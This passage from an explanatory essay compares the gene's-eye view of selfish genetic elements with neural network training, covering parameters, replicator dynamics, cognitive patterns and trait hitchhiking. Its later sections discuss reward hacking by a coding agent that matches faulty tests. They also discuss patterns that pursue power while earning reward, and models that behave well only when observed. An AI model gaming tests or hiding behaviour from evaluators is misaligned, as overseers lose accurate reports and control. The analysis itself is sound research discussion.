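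Chang and colleagues point out, however, that suppressors are also common in some populations without *SD*, such as one in Texas, so at least some of them may have become common for other reasons. Biologists can also overestimate how thoroughly suppression works. Larracuente and colleagues describe new evidence that *Stellate*, a sex-ratio distorter in fruit flies long regarded as a largely suppressed relic, is still active in natural populations.

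### When suppression fails

Genes close to an outlaw on the same chromosome are usually inherited with it, so they can benefit from making it stronger. *SD* has at least three such enhancers. Both *SD* and the *t* haplotype also have inversions, reversed stretches of chromosome that prevent reshuffling and keep the outlaw together with its enhancers. Selection can therefore assemble a set of genes that work well together at the expense of the rest of the organism. However, a nearby gene can also suppress the outlaw. A suppressor that arises next to the ordinary allele avoids being passed on with the outlaw, and Veller found that selection usually favours it more strongly than a suppressor on another chromosome.

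This matters most for weak drivers. In one of Veller's examples, carriers pass the driver to 52.5% of their offspring, and two copies lower an animal's fitness by 10%. At equilibrium, the driver lowers average fitness by 2.5%. By Veller's formulas, a suppressor on another chromosome has an advantage of only about 0.13%, so it can't spread if it lowers fitness by more than that. Scott and West's condition is easier to meet because their suppressor removes the driver's harm. The suppressor in Veller's model only makes transmission fair, so animals with two copies of the driver are still less fit.

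The harm from several weak distorters could also add up. If ten distorters each affected a different trait and reduced the organism's fitness by 1%, together they would reduce it by almost 10%, yet a suppressor of any one of them would spread only if the suppressor itself reduced fitness by less than 1%. Scott and West's long-run model does not address this case, because it follows the distortion of one trait at a time.

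Suppression can also take a long time to evolve. With θ = 0.04 and the mutation rates and genome size from one of Scott and West's examples, a new distorter appears every 2.5 million generations and its suppressor about 104,000 generations later. The average distortion over the whole period is small, but nearly all of it may occur in the 104,000 generations before the suppressor appears.

Some outlaws seem to escape suppression. Presgraves and colleagues say that biologists know of no suppressors of the *t* haplotype or of an X-linked driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, although both appear ancient. They do not know why some drivers readily give rise to suppressors and others do not. A maternally inherited microbe that kills male offspring of the butterfly *Acraea encedon* is a similar case. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* reports that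 naturalists recorded *A. encedon* populations with 20 females per male in the 1920s and that later surveys found the same ratio.

A population may even die out before a suppressor evolves. Hamilton modelled this danger in 1967 for a driving Y chromosome, whose carriers have only sons. Suppose 1% of males have such a Y, every female mates once at random, and all families are the same size. The ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles each generation, because an ordinary male has only half as many sons. The driving Y keeps spreading even as females become scarce. After ten generations, 91% of males have it, and daughters have fallen from about half of births to 4%.

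### Do outlaws favour the gene's-eye view?

The gene's-eye view leads us to expect outlaws wherever a gene can leave more copies without helping the rest of the genome. It also suggests where to look, such as mitochondria, sex chromosomes and genes that affect how much an embryo takes from its mother. Ågren and Patten credit Haig's version with new predictions about imprinting that have largely held up. An account in which all adaptations are for the good of the organism gives no reason to expect a *t* haplotype that cripples half of a male's sperm, and has to treat it as an exception.

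Biologists discovered outlaws before the gene's-eye view was developed. Sergey Gershenson reported a driving X chromosome in 1928, and in 1945 Gunnar Östergren wrote that certain extra chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves". The gene's-eye view later offered a general explanation for such cases, which had looked like a collection of oddities.

Outlaws are strong evidence against the view that selection always acts on organisms. They do not show that it always acts on genes, because they also fit a theory in which selection acts at several levels, as in Lewontin's account of the *t* allele.

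It is still useful to think of organisms as maximizing their fitness, even though outlaw genes exist. This approach requires selection to favor the same outcomes for most of an organism's genes, and the suppression of outlaws helps explain why it so often does. Scott and West conclude that assuming fitness maximization will often remain reasonable even if selfish genetic elements are common. A biologist studying wing shape can usually ignore outlaws, but one studying sex ratios or embryo growth has to check for them.

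## Treating a gene as an agent

Biologists often describe outlaws as if they had motives. They might say that a driving X chromosome "wants" its carrier to have daughters, though nobody thinks DNA has desires. In a passage of *The Selfish Gene* that Ågren and Patten quote, Dawkins allowed himself to write as if genes had conscious aims, provided he could always translate his "sloppy language back into respectable terms".

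### Translating "the gene wants"

Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, roughly translates the sentence "a gene in a mother wants her to care for her young" into a claim about survival. Genes that make mothers care for their young tend to survive in those young, while genes that make mothers neglect them tend to end up in dead infants, so the gene pool fills with genes for care.

To turn this into a claim about allele frequencies, suppose that mothers with one copy of a rare allele C raise three young to adulthood, while other mothers raise two. Half of the young inherit C, so a copy in a mother leaves 1.5 copies on average. A copy in a father doesn't affect care and leaves one. If the sexes carry equal numbers of copies, the overall average is 1.25, and C rises from 1% of the gene pool to about 1.2% in one generation. A biologist could check this by counting, without assuming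 that the allele wants anything.

Some sentences fail the test. "Genes in grouse want to protect the food supply" becomes "alleles that make grouse hold back from breeding become more common than alleles that do not", which is false if the grouse in the same population that don't hold back leave more young.

The translation always compares an allele with an alternative. Caring for young takes many genes, but Dawkins points out that when geneticists speak of a gene "for" something, they mean a gene that accounts for a difference between individuals. If an allele damaged the brain so that its carriers could not learn to read, its normal alternative would count as a gene for reading. He compares the genome to a recipe, where changing one word can change the whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to a particular word. Haig (2012), in *The Strategic Gene*, defines a gene's phenotype as its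 effects relative to some alternative, and its environment as everything that the alternatives share.

### One molecule, every copy, or a lineage

It is less clear what the agent is supposed to be. When a worker honeybee dies from stinging, a single DNA molecule in her cells, if treated as the agent, has sacrificed itself for its copies in other bees. If the agent is instead all the copies of an allele, it has lost a small part of itself and gained more elsewhere, which looks selfish.

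In *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, Gardner and Welch (2011) say that Dawkins, when he was being most explicit, treated all the copies of an allele together as the agent, but that most applications of the idea use a physical piece of DNA, such as a transposon. Gardner and Welch prefer the physical piece because an allele already comes with a particular effect, so it is more like a strategy than something that could choose between strategies. We can at least imagine a piece of DNA "deciding" which protein to encode.

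Treating all copies of an allele as one agent also gives bad predictions when the allele is common. Such an agent would make its carriers help strangers, since most strangers carry it too. But selection does not favour this, because sharing a common allele does not make strangers related.

Haig's "strategic gene" is a lineage of physical copies, which is more than one molecule but usually fewer than all the copies of an allele. This definition fits the bee that dies when she stings, because the copies that gain from her death descend from the same recent ancestor as her own. Gardner and Welch object that a set of copies related by descent is a statistical object, and that it is hard to see how a statistical object could cause anything. Their objection matters if the strategic gene is supposed to cause the sting, but it matters less if the strategic gene is only a way of keeping track of which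 copies gain.

### A gene that maximizes its inclusive fitness

Gardner and Welch adapted Grafen's link between population genetics and maximizing organisms by replacing the organism with a piece of DNA. Their population consists of gene positions, the places a piece of DNA can occupy. For example, if two animals have three cells each, and each cell has two sets of chromosomes with four genes per set, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 positions. A gene's fitness is the expected number of positions in the next generation that get their DNA from it. An allele that drives or copies itself to a new place therefore gains fitness even if the organism does not.

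The gene's strategy is the phenotype that its allele produces, and its goal is to maximize

*H* = 1 + Σ *r*ⱼ *a*ⱼ.

Here *a*ⱼ is the effect of the gene's phenotype on the fitness of a gene in role *j*, such as "the gene itself" or "the matching gene in a neighbour", and *r*ⱼ is the relatedness between the two genes. The expression is the gene's own inclusive fitness. Gardner and Welch prove results about genes that parallel Grafen's results about organisms. They stress that defining a goal this way does not imply that genes reach it, because mutation and chance also affect evolution.

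The model assumes a fixed number of positions, no built-in differences between them, and the same pattern of social partners for every gene. It also assumes that each gene alone controls its own strategy. This last assumption is very restrictive, because a trait such as an eye depends on many genes and on the environment. Gardner and Welch accept that most gene-level adaptations will have to be things like proteins, though one could in principle break an eye down into many such adaptations.

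The model allows genes to interact in any way, but *H* includes only additive effects, estimated by regression in the current population. The goal can therefore change whenever gene frequencies change, as with the regression version of Hamilton's rule. This makes *H* more useful for describing current selection than for predicting where a population will end up.

### The quarrel over "selfish"

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley wrote that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". She thought that selfishness requires motives, and she accused Dawkins of attributing imaginary motives to genes to argue that people are selfish too.

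Dawkins replied that biologists define selfishness by its effects, and he denied having any theory of human emotions. An entity is altruistic if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. An oak would be altruistic in this sense if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so cast less shade on nearby saplings.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologized for losing her temper but kept her objection to calling genes selfish. She argued that a word's technical sense should be a narrower version of its ordinary one, while the technical sense of "selfish" lies entirely outside the ordinary sense. Physicists can safely call a property of quarks "charm" because nobody could take it literally, but many sentences about selfish genes also make sense as claims about selfish people.

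Dawkins was right that his claims do not depend on motives, as the translation of the sentence about mothers shows, but Midgley was right that "selfish" is a misleading word. Gardner and Welch add that if the agent is a piece of DNA, some genes are altruists even by Dawkins's definition, because selection can favour a piece that lowers its own fitness to help related pieces.

### Do the parts share a purpose?

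As Ågren and Patten explain, Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that treating something as an agent assumes unity of purpose, meaning its parts all work towards the same goal.

A single gene passes this test almost automatically, because its parts nearly always reach the next generation together. But that alone doesn't make it useful to treat the gene as an agent. The parts of a passive stretch of DNA are also inherited together, yet that DNA does nothing that a goal could explain.

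An organism also passes the test, except for any traits that outlaw genes distort. Dawkins wrote, in a line that Ågren quotes, that a vehicle deserves the name "in inverse proportion to the number of outlaw replicators that it contains". But what the outlaws do seems to matter more than how many there are. An outlaw that acts only on sperm, for example, gives no reason to doubt that the animal's eyes and legs work towards a common end.

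An ant colony can be treated as a single agent in some activities but not in others. The queen and workers all gain when the colony finds food or drives off an attacker. But if the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to her sisters and only 1/4 to her brothers, while the queen's is 1/2 to both her daughters and her sons. Selection on workers therefore favours putting three times as much food into new queens as into males, while selection on the queen favours an equal split. Gardner and Welch note that Gardner and Grafen have justified treating a group as a maximizing agent when its members are clones and so lack this kind of conflict.

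A loose flock of unrelated birds does not count as an agent, even if it turns in the air like a single animal, because its members' interests conflict. A bird that moves to the middle is safer from hawks, but it leaves another bird at the edge.

### Predictions and mistakes

In a review of Okasha's book, Gardner (2019) objects that it concentrates on how well the idea of an agent describes living things. He thinks scientists should care more about whether the idea leads to testable hypotheses.

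Genomic imprinting is the best case for gene-level agency. Suppose an embryo can take extra food from its mother, which raises its own chance of survival by 0.1 but costs her 0.3 future young, all by another male. The effect on inclusive fitness depends on whose it is:

- a gene from the mother: 0.1 − ½ × 0.3 = −0.05
- a gene from the father: 0.1 − 0 × 0.3 = +0.10
- the embryo as a whole: 0.1 − ¼ × 0.3 = +0.025.

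This reasoning led Haig to expect that growth-promoting genes would be active when inherited from the father and silent when inherited from the mother, as happens with *Igf2* in mice. Biologists have since extended the reasoning to other traits. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* predicts that genes from the mother favour at least as much investment in tasting bad as genes from the father, because siblings on the mother's side benefit when predators learn to avoid the family. In *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, Kennedy and Higginson (2025) use game theory to argue that the side willing to take greater risks with the body's health can deter the other from escalating.

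Gene-level reasoning also predicts conflict over sex ratios, since a gene on the Y chromosome is passed on only through sons and a mitochondrial gene only through daughters. Ågren considers the 1967 paper on sex ratios the best example of the gene's-eye view in Hamilton's work.

The X chromosome has been harder to predict. Females have two and males have one, so an X spends two thirds of its time in females. This suggests that it should accumulate alleles that help females at the expense of males. Ågren and Patten describe a model in which Patten found the reverse. Suppose a rare allele can raise fitness by up to *S* in one sex and lower it by up to *T* in the other. A male's single copy has its full effect, because his cells compensate for having only one X. In a female, suppose one copy does a quarter of the full harm, or three quarters of the full good. If selection is weak,

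- an allele that helps males spreads if *S*/3 > (2/3) × *T*/4, or *S* > 0.5*T*
- an allele that helps females spreads if (2/3) × 3*S*/4 > *T*/3, or *S* > 0.67*T*.

Alleles that help males therefore spread more easily. If one copy had the same effect in both sexes, alleles that help females would have the advantage. The original argument was right that females matter more to the spread of an X chromosome, but it left out how strongly one copy acts in each sex.

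Thinking of genes as strategists can also lead biologists to see too much conflict. Plants usually inherit chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, from only one parent, as they do mitochondria, so by the same reasoning both should conflict with the nucleus. Yet conflicts between chloroplasts and the nucleus seem to be extremely rare. Godfrey-Smith calls this way of thinking a trap because people who start seeing agents with agendas find it hard to stop.

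Ågren and Patten defend "licensed anthropomorphizing", a term they take from Grafen. A biologist asks what she would do if she were a gene on the X chromosome. The licence comes from a mathematical model, which she then builds to check whether alleles with that effect would spread. They think biologists should not skip the first step, because some population-genetic models of imprinting made such narrow assumptions about mating and genetics that they obscured the conflict between the parents' genes.

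A model of kittiwake chicks that Dickins describes shows why the second step matters. An "ejector" pushes its nestmate out to die, while a "huddler" avoids fighting. Two huddlers both survive, an ejector always survives beside a huddler, and if both chicks are ejectors, one dies. An ejector therefore survives at least as often as a huddler would, whatever its nestmate does. But with these payoffs, a rare ejector allele would disappear if the nestmates were full siblings. Half of the ejectors would have an ejector as a nestmate, so only 75% of ejectors would survive, while nearly all huddlers would.

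### When genes and organisms give the same answer

Gene-level and organism-level reasoning agree about a trait if all the genes that affect it have the same chance of reaching each offspring and the same relatedness to everyone the trait affects. They can also agree when relatedness differs, if the genes cannot respond to the difference. For example, if the genes in the embryo acted the same way whichever parent they came from, each would gain 0.025 on average from taking the extra food, the same as the embryo.

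When these conditions fail and nothing stops the gene, only the gene-level prediction is right. For example, someone reasoning about what is good for a plant would not expect it to carry a mitochondrial gene that destroys its pollen.

The organism-level prediction can be correct when other genes have suppressed an outlaw. Fisher's argument works for wild *Drosophila simulans*, for example, because *Nmy* silences the sex-ratio distorter *Dox*. A gene-level account can explain this too, but only if it includes the suppressor.

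Sometimes neither kind of agent is much help. Every child in the malarial example would be better off with exactly one sickle-cell allele, but a biologist needs the survival rates of all three genotypes to predict how common the allele will become.

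## Does gradient descent select anything? Parameters as the unit

An allele has rivals and leaves more or fewer copies than they do, so biologists can treat it as if it wanted to spread. The parameters of a neural network look like the counterpart of genes, since they store the results of training. But it only makes sense to ask what a parameter "wants" if training resembles natural selection closely enough for a parameter to gain or lose by it.

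Some comparisons between training and evolution don't depend on whether training is a kind of selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares the training program to evolution and the trained network to a brain. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness, roughly speaking, but people mostly don't care how common their alleles are, and some decide not to have children. A network could likewise end up with a goal that differs from its training objective. A footnote says that the comparison is unlikely to survive close scrutiny and is only "an evocative analogy", but that is enough for the paper's purpose.

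### One network, changed all at once

Lewontin's conditions require a population whose members differ. An ordinary training run has one network, and each parameter has one value at a time. At every step the training program overwrites that value with a slightly different one, so the old and new values never compete. Developers often copy the network onto many chips to speed up training, but they keep the copies identical. If they train twenty different networks and keep the best, they select among networks, but they keep or discard each network's parameters together.

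The changes also arise differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, while gradient descent calculates which small changes would reduce the error. In a network with a billion parameters, a helpful random change to the parameters typically reduces the error by only about 1/30,000 as much as a gradient step of the same small size. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, liken gradient-based learning to Lamarck's theory of evolution and contrast it with Darwin's, in which random variation is enough.

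Blind mutation can still change parameters in the same way as gradient descent, on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a method that randomly mutates a network's parameters and accepts or rejects each mutation according to its effect on the error. If the mutations are small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and averaging over many runs removes the noise. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) establishes a similar equivalence for a class of evolutionary algorithms and connects it to population genetics. Gradient descent can therefore produce the same changes as these processes without generating variants that succeed or fail.

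Gradient descent also changes all the parameters together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, and the input 1 should give the output 6. If *u* and *v* both start at 1, the squared error is 25. With a step size of 0.05, both move to 1.5 and the error falls by 10.9. Changing either alone would have reduced it by 4.75, and those two reductions add up to 9.5, so about 1.4 of the improvement comes from changing both and can't be credited to either.

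### Does selection need a population?

Arthur argues that training can count as selection without a population. His conditions for cumulative selection are that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that a state tends to last about as long as the states just before it. He applies them to stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a random sample of the training data and so makes the parameters vary randomly. Parameters change more slowly near their best values, so good values last longer. A small step size keeps each state similar to the one before it, so the two tend to last about as long. The combination lock whose wheels stop at the right letters also meets the conditions, although there is only one lock and nothing copies it.

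Sober has called natural selection an "intrinsically population level" process. Arthur replies that one can select a dish using a single copy of the menu. That is true, but a menu lists several dishes to choose from, while gradient descent calculates one new set of parameters and adopts it.

Arthur also considers the objection that the gradient biases the changes, so they are not purely random. He answers that breeders also control the variation among offspring, and that selective breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions. But a dog breeder controls which dogs mate, and the mutations in the puppies are as blind as those in wolves. Training can also work without any randomness. The one-parameter network that moved from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28 used the same example at every step. By Arthur's first condition this was not cumulative selection, yet the network's error fell as it would in a run with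 random samples.

His conditions may also be too broad. A marble in a bowl of honey that someone keeps gently shaking seems to meet all three, because its position varies randomly, it moves quickly where the bowl is steep and slowly near the bottom, and each position is close to the last. Yet few people would say that the bowl selects anything. Arthur says he included neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, and they are a less convincing example than the lock, where at least the letters change at random and the right ones stay.

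### One equation for selection and learning

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts from the mathematics instead. The selection term of the Price equation equals a trait's variance times the slope of fitness against the trait. Gradient descent multiplies a step size by a slope, so the two calculations have the same form.

For example, take a large population of one-parameter networks whose values of *w* average 1, with a variance of 0.001. If each network leaves copies in proportion to *e*<sup>−error</sup>, the slope is 16 and selection raises the average *w* by about 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would move a single network's *w* by the same amount.

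Frank extends this to a general formula for changes in parameters or traits:

Δ**θ** = **M f** + **b** + **ξ**.

Here **f** is the force, usually the slope of performance, and **M** is the metric, which sets how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias, **b**, is change from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and **ξ** is random noise. Natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and the widely used training method Adam all fit the formula.

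Frank describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so showing that training fits it doesn't show that training is selection. The metric also means different things in the two cases. In a population, it measures how much the members differ, and selection stops if they are all the same. In gradient descent, developers choose the metric, and a single network learns without a population of other networks that differ from it.

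Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) reverse the comparison in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, treating evolution as a kind of learning, with a loss function (a measure of error) in place of fitness. On their account, learning is the more general process, and natural selection begins when some of the slowly changing variables become able to replicate. This fits the idea that training and evolution are related, but it doesn't make training a case of natural selection.

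In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) criticizes Frank's formula as "taxonomic rather than generative" because it labels the parts of a training method without showing whether any evolving population would behave that way. Grimmer therefore starts with a large asexual population in which mutation is blind and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. He divides the population into small groups and follows each group's descendants. Each lineage's average genotype changes as in stochastic gradient descent if the noise has a particular size, which depends on the mutation rate and any change in the group's variance. Adam fits this model only with a modified momentum term.

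This result is stronger than a shared formula, but an ordinary training run still differs from Grimmer's population. The run's noise comes from sampling data and may not have the size he requires. The run also follows only one lineage, whereas reconstructing the whole population means following many and giving more weight to those with higher accumulated fitness.

Like Fisher, Grimmer treats an asexual genome as a single allele. So even if training simulated evolution exactly, the counterpart of an allele would be the network's complete set of parameters.

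### A population of possible outputs

There is something more like a population in a network's outputs. For any given prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and reinforcement learning raises some of these probabilities at the expense of others. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability, or share, of reply *i*, let *r*ᵢ be its reward, and let *r̄* be the average reward, with each reply weighted by its share. The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, is

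d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Replies with above-average rewards become more common and the others become rarer. With only two replies, the equation has the same form as the formula for the spread of dark moths when their advantage is small.

Whether training follows this equation depends on the method. Networks usually produce probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives each reply a score *y*ᵢ and sets its share to

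*x*ᵢ = *e*<sup>*y*ᵢ</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>*y*ⱼ</sup>.

A reply's share therefore grows at a rate of *x*ᵢ times the difference between how fast its own score is rising and how fast scores are rising on average. Two methods of reinforcement learning change the scores differently:

- natural policy gradient: d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*
- ordinary policy gradient: d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, while the ordinary method uses how much the scores change. Under the natural method, the average rise in the scores is zero, so the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that the ordinary method has an extra factor of *x*ᵢ.

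Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, with an average reward of 0.41.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reward minus average | −0.21 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| Rate of change, natural policy gradient | −0.105 | +0.027 | +0.078 |
| Rate of change, ordinary policy gradient | −0.038 | +0.017 | +0.021 |

One step of size 1 at the natural rates changes the shares to 0.395, 0.327 and 0.278, and the average reward rises from 0.41 to about 0.465. The Price equation gives the same increase of 0.055, which equals the variance of the rewards.

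Under the ordinary method, C barely grows faster than B despite its much higher reward, because C is rarer. The effect is much larger for very rare replies. If there are only two replies, with rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a 50% share, the better one spreads half as fast under the ordinary method as under the natural one. When the better reply's share is 1%, it spreads about a fiftieth as fast. Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor because, when circumstances change, it makes a system slow to return to an action it had abandoned. Their version learned faster in several simple card games, including two forms of poker.

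The extra factor also matters when rewards are equal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that mixes several fixed ways of behaving and learns how often to use each. It proves that if two of them tie for the highest reward, ordinary policy gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the one that starts out more common to the other, whereas the replicator equation would leave that ratio unchanged. Ordinary policy gradient therefore favours what is already common as well as what earns more reward.

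This population consists of possible replies and their probabilities. Frank allows for this, since his frequencies can be any positive weights with a fixed total. The replicator equation is exact only if training can adjust each reply's score separately. In a real network, many replies depend on the same parameters, so making one reply more likely changes the probabilities of others, including replies to different prompts.

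### What a single parameter lacks

Of Lloyd's four questions about units of selection, the case for parameters is strongest on the question of which entity passes on its structure. Each training step changes parameters only slightly, so they carry what the network has learned into the next step, much as genes carry adaptations into the next generation. But a parameter's value lasts through training by staying in place, without being copied. When developers copy a finished network, they copy every parameter once, whatever its value, so no value becomes more common than its alternatives.

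The interactor is the whole network, because the training objective scores the network's outputs. The design-like traits also depend on many parameters working together. A single parameter doesn't have a stable effect. In the network that multiplies its input by *u* and *v*, for example, gradient descent increases *u* from 1 if *v* is 1, but decreases it if *v* is −1. The values 2 and 3 solve the problem, and so do −2 and −3, but 2 and −3 give an output with the wrong sign.

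An allele's effect can also depend on the allele it is paired with, as it does for the sickle-cell allele. But copies of that allele occur in many children, paired with different alleles, so biologists can measure its average effect on survival. A parameter is combined with only one set of values for the other parameters at a time, and those values change with every training step.

A parameter also does not seem to be a beneficiary. An allele gains by leaving more copies, but a parameter that moves from 1 to 1.5 has not gained anything. It cannot act like an outlaw gene either, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter to reduce the same error. Developers often add a rule that pulls all parameters towards zero, which Frank counts as a bias. Parameters that contribute little then end up near zero, but this does not give any of them a separate interest.

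Dawkins could translate "the gene wants" into a claim about which alleles become more common. "This parameter wants to increase" could only mean that increasing it would reduce the network's error, which is a claim about the network.

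## Behavioural traits and circuits as what spreads in training

A habit of behaviour can have a stable effect for training to favour, while a single parameter has none. If a coding agent tends to check its work before finishing, the habit affects its reward on thousands of tasks, and training strengthens or weakens the habit accordingly. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris built a theory around this idea called the behavioral selection model. Its units are cognitive patterns, which are computations within an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it causes.

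For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that starts a grabbing routine whenever rubbish appears in the middle of its camera image. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens the circuits that led the robot to grab it.

One way to measure a pattern's influence is to disable it and see how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change. Suppose the robot grabs a nearby can 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with the pattern disabled. If more training changes these figures to 99% and 50%, the pattern has gained influence. But the measure can mislead when patterns duplicate each other. If each of two patterns is enough to make the robot grab the can, disabling only one changes nothing, so neither seems to have any influence.

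### From a coding agent's actions to a pattern's influence

Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which patterns training favours. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that judges the work. The main arrows are

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → the pattern's influence after training → long-term effects on the world.

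To predict how a pattern will fare, we ask which actions it leads to and how much those actions raise its influence. Suppose 5 of every 100 tests are faulty and require the wrong output. An agent passes 95 tests if its pattern leads it to write correct code, and all 100 if its pattern leads it to write whatever the tests require. Suppose also that each pattern controls whole tasks, reward is the fraction of tests passed, and training follows the replicator equation. The ratio of test-matching to correct coding then grows by about 5% with each step of size 1, and test-matching climbs from 1% of tasks to 99% in about 184 steps.

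In this graph, three kinds of pattern can earn the highest possible reward:

- a pattern that aims at reward itself
- a pattern that aims at some long-term effect, such as power, and earns reward now because it needs influence later
- a collection of narrower patterns, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

All three can lead to the same actions in training, so the graph cannot show which will develop. That also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include how common a pattern was before RL and how easily a network can represent it. They compare the whole process to Bayesian updating. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that the algebra is the same in a simple case, where a type's share replaces a hypothesis's probability and the type's fitness replaces how well the hypothesis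 predicted the observation.

Reward can also act only on what the network does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a network's exploration therefore determines which behaviours and motivations reward can act on. Large training runs explore more. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run with over 100 million attempts at tasks. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would appear about 100 times in a run of that size.

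Developers add another kind of selection when they test a trained model and decide whether to release it. This selects against patterns that earn reward but look bad in the tests, and favours patterns that produce good behaviour only when developers are observing the model.

### How much is a cognitive pattern like an allele?

Writing correct code and matching the tests are patterns of behaviour that compete to control the same decision, much as two alleles compete for the same place on a chromosome. Each pattern is also active in many tasks, alongside different combinations of other patterns. Researchers can therefore ask of a pattern, though not of a parameter, how much reward the agent earns on average when the pattern is active, just as biologists measure an allele's average effect on survival.

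But nothing copies a cognitive pattern during training. A pattern gains influence because training changes the parameters that produce it, and the same changes may alter what it does. A mutation turns one allele into another at a definite moment, but training can adjust a pattern slightly at every step, so the pattern may end up quite different without a rival ever replacing it. The robot's rubbish-grabbing pattern might gradually become a pattern for grabbing anything small, and it would be hard to say whether the old pattern had spread or a new one had replaced it.

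Patterns may not have clear boundaries either, since several can use the same parameters. Some evidence suggests that a network's neurons (small computing units) are more specialized than researchers had assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa treats the conclusion as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a pattern such as "match the tests" presumably involves many neurons, and knowing what each one does would not show where the pattern begins and ends.

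### Would this be a better vocabulary?

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers should describe language models in these terms. He says that good science often depends on the right concepts, and that the current ones are probably not the best available. He thinks concepts that match how training changes a model might be more helpful for understanding, predicting and aligning models. This is close to Dawkins's claim about the Necker cube, that a change of view can be worthwhile without being more correct.

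One objection is that the vocabulary is too flexible. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation, a kind of cognitive pattern, can describe any behaviour, because one can always suppose a separate motivation for each action in each situation. They consider this useful because it lets them describe goals and mere habits in the same terms. But researchers can't use the vocabulary to predict what an AI will do until they restrict which patterns they will consider.

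It is also hard to tell which pattern training strengthens when it rewards an action. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it is allowed to cheat on a task. They hope that if the model cheats, it will do so because it is following instructions, so that training strengthens instruction-following and not a desire for reward. Puria warns that training might strengthen the desire for reward anyway and merely tie it to the kind of environment where the model cheated. The model's actions during training could be the same in both cases.

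These objections do not rule out the vocabulary, since biologists talked usefully about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. However, those biologists could use breeding experiments to count genes without seeing them. Researchers need a similar method for cognitive patterns, and one approach is to start with traits they can measure directly.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

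When Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, he selected only for tameness. Within a few generations, some also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that RL can change language models in a similar way. They call it "trait hitchhiking" when a trait that the reward does not explicitly target becomes more or less common as training makes some replies more likely than others.

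To describe this, they derive a version of the Price equation. The members of the population are pairs of a prompt and a reply, each with some probability. Let *s* be a pair's score for a trait, such as flattery, and let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω Δ*s*).

The two terms are selection and transmission, as in biology. If the trait is a property of the text, the transmission term is zero, because a reply is equally flattering whichever version of the network produces it.

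The three replies used to illustrate the replicator equation can also show hitchhiking. A, B and C had shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one step changed these to 0.395, 0.327 and 0.278, so the values of ω are 0.79, 1.09 and 1.39. Suppose only C contains flattery, and C's high reward is for something else, such as a correct answer. The covariance between flattery and ω is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.2 = 0.078, so flattery rises from 20% of replies to 27.8% even though it added nothing to the reward.

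Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. Every reply had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Some replies also had a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality. Over 2,000 training updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

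#### Following hints

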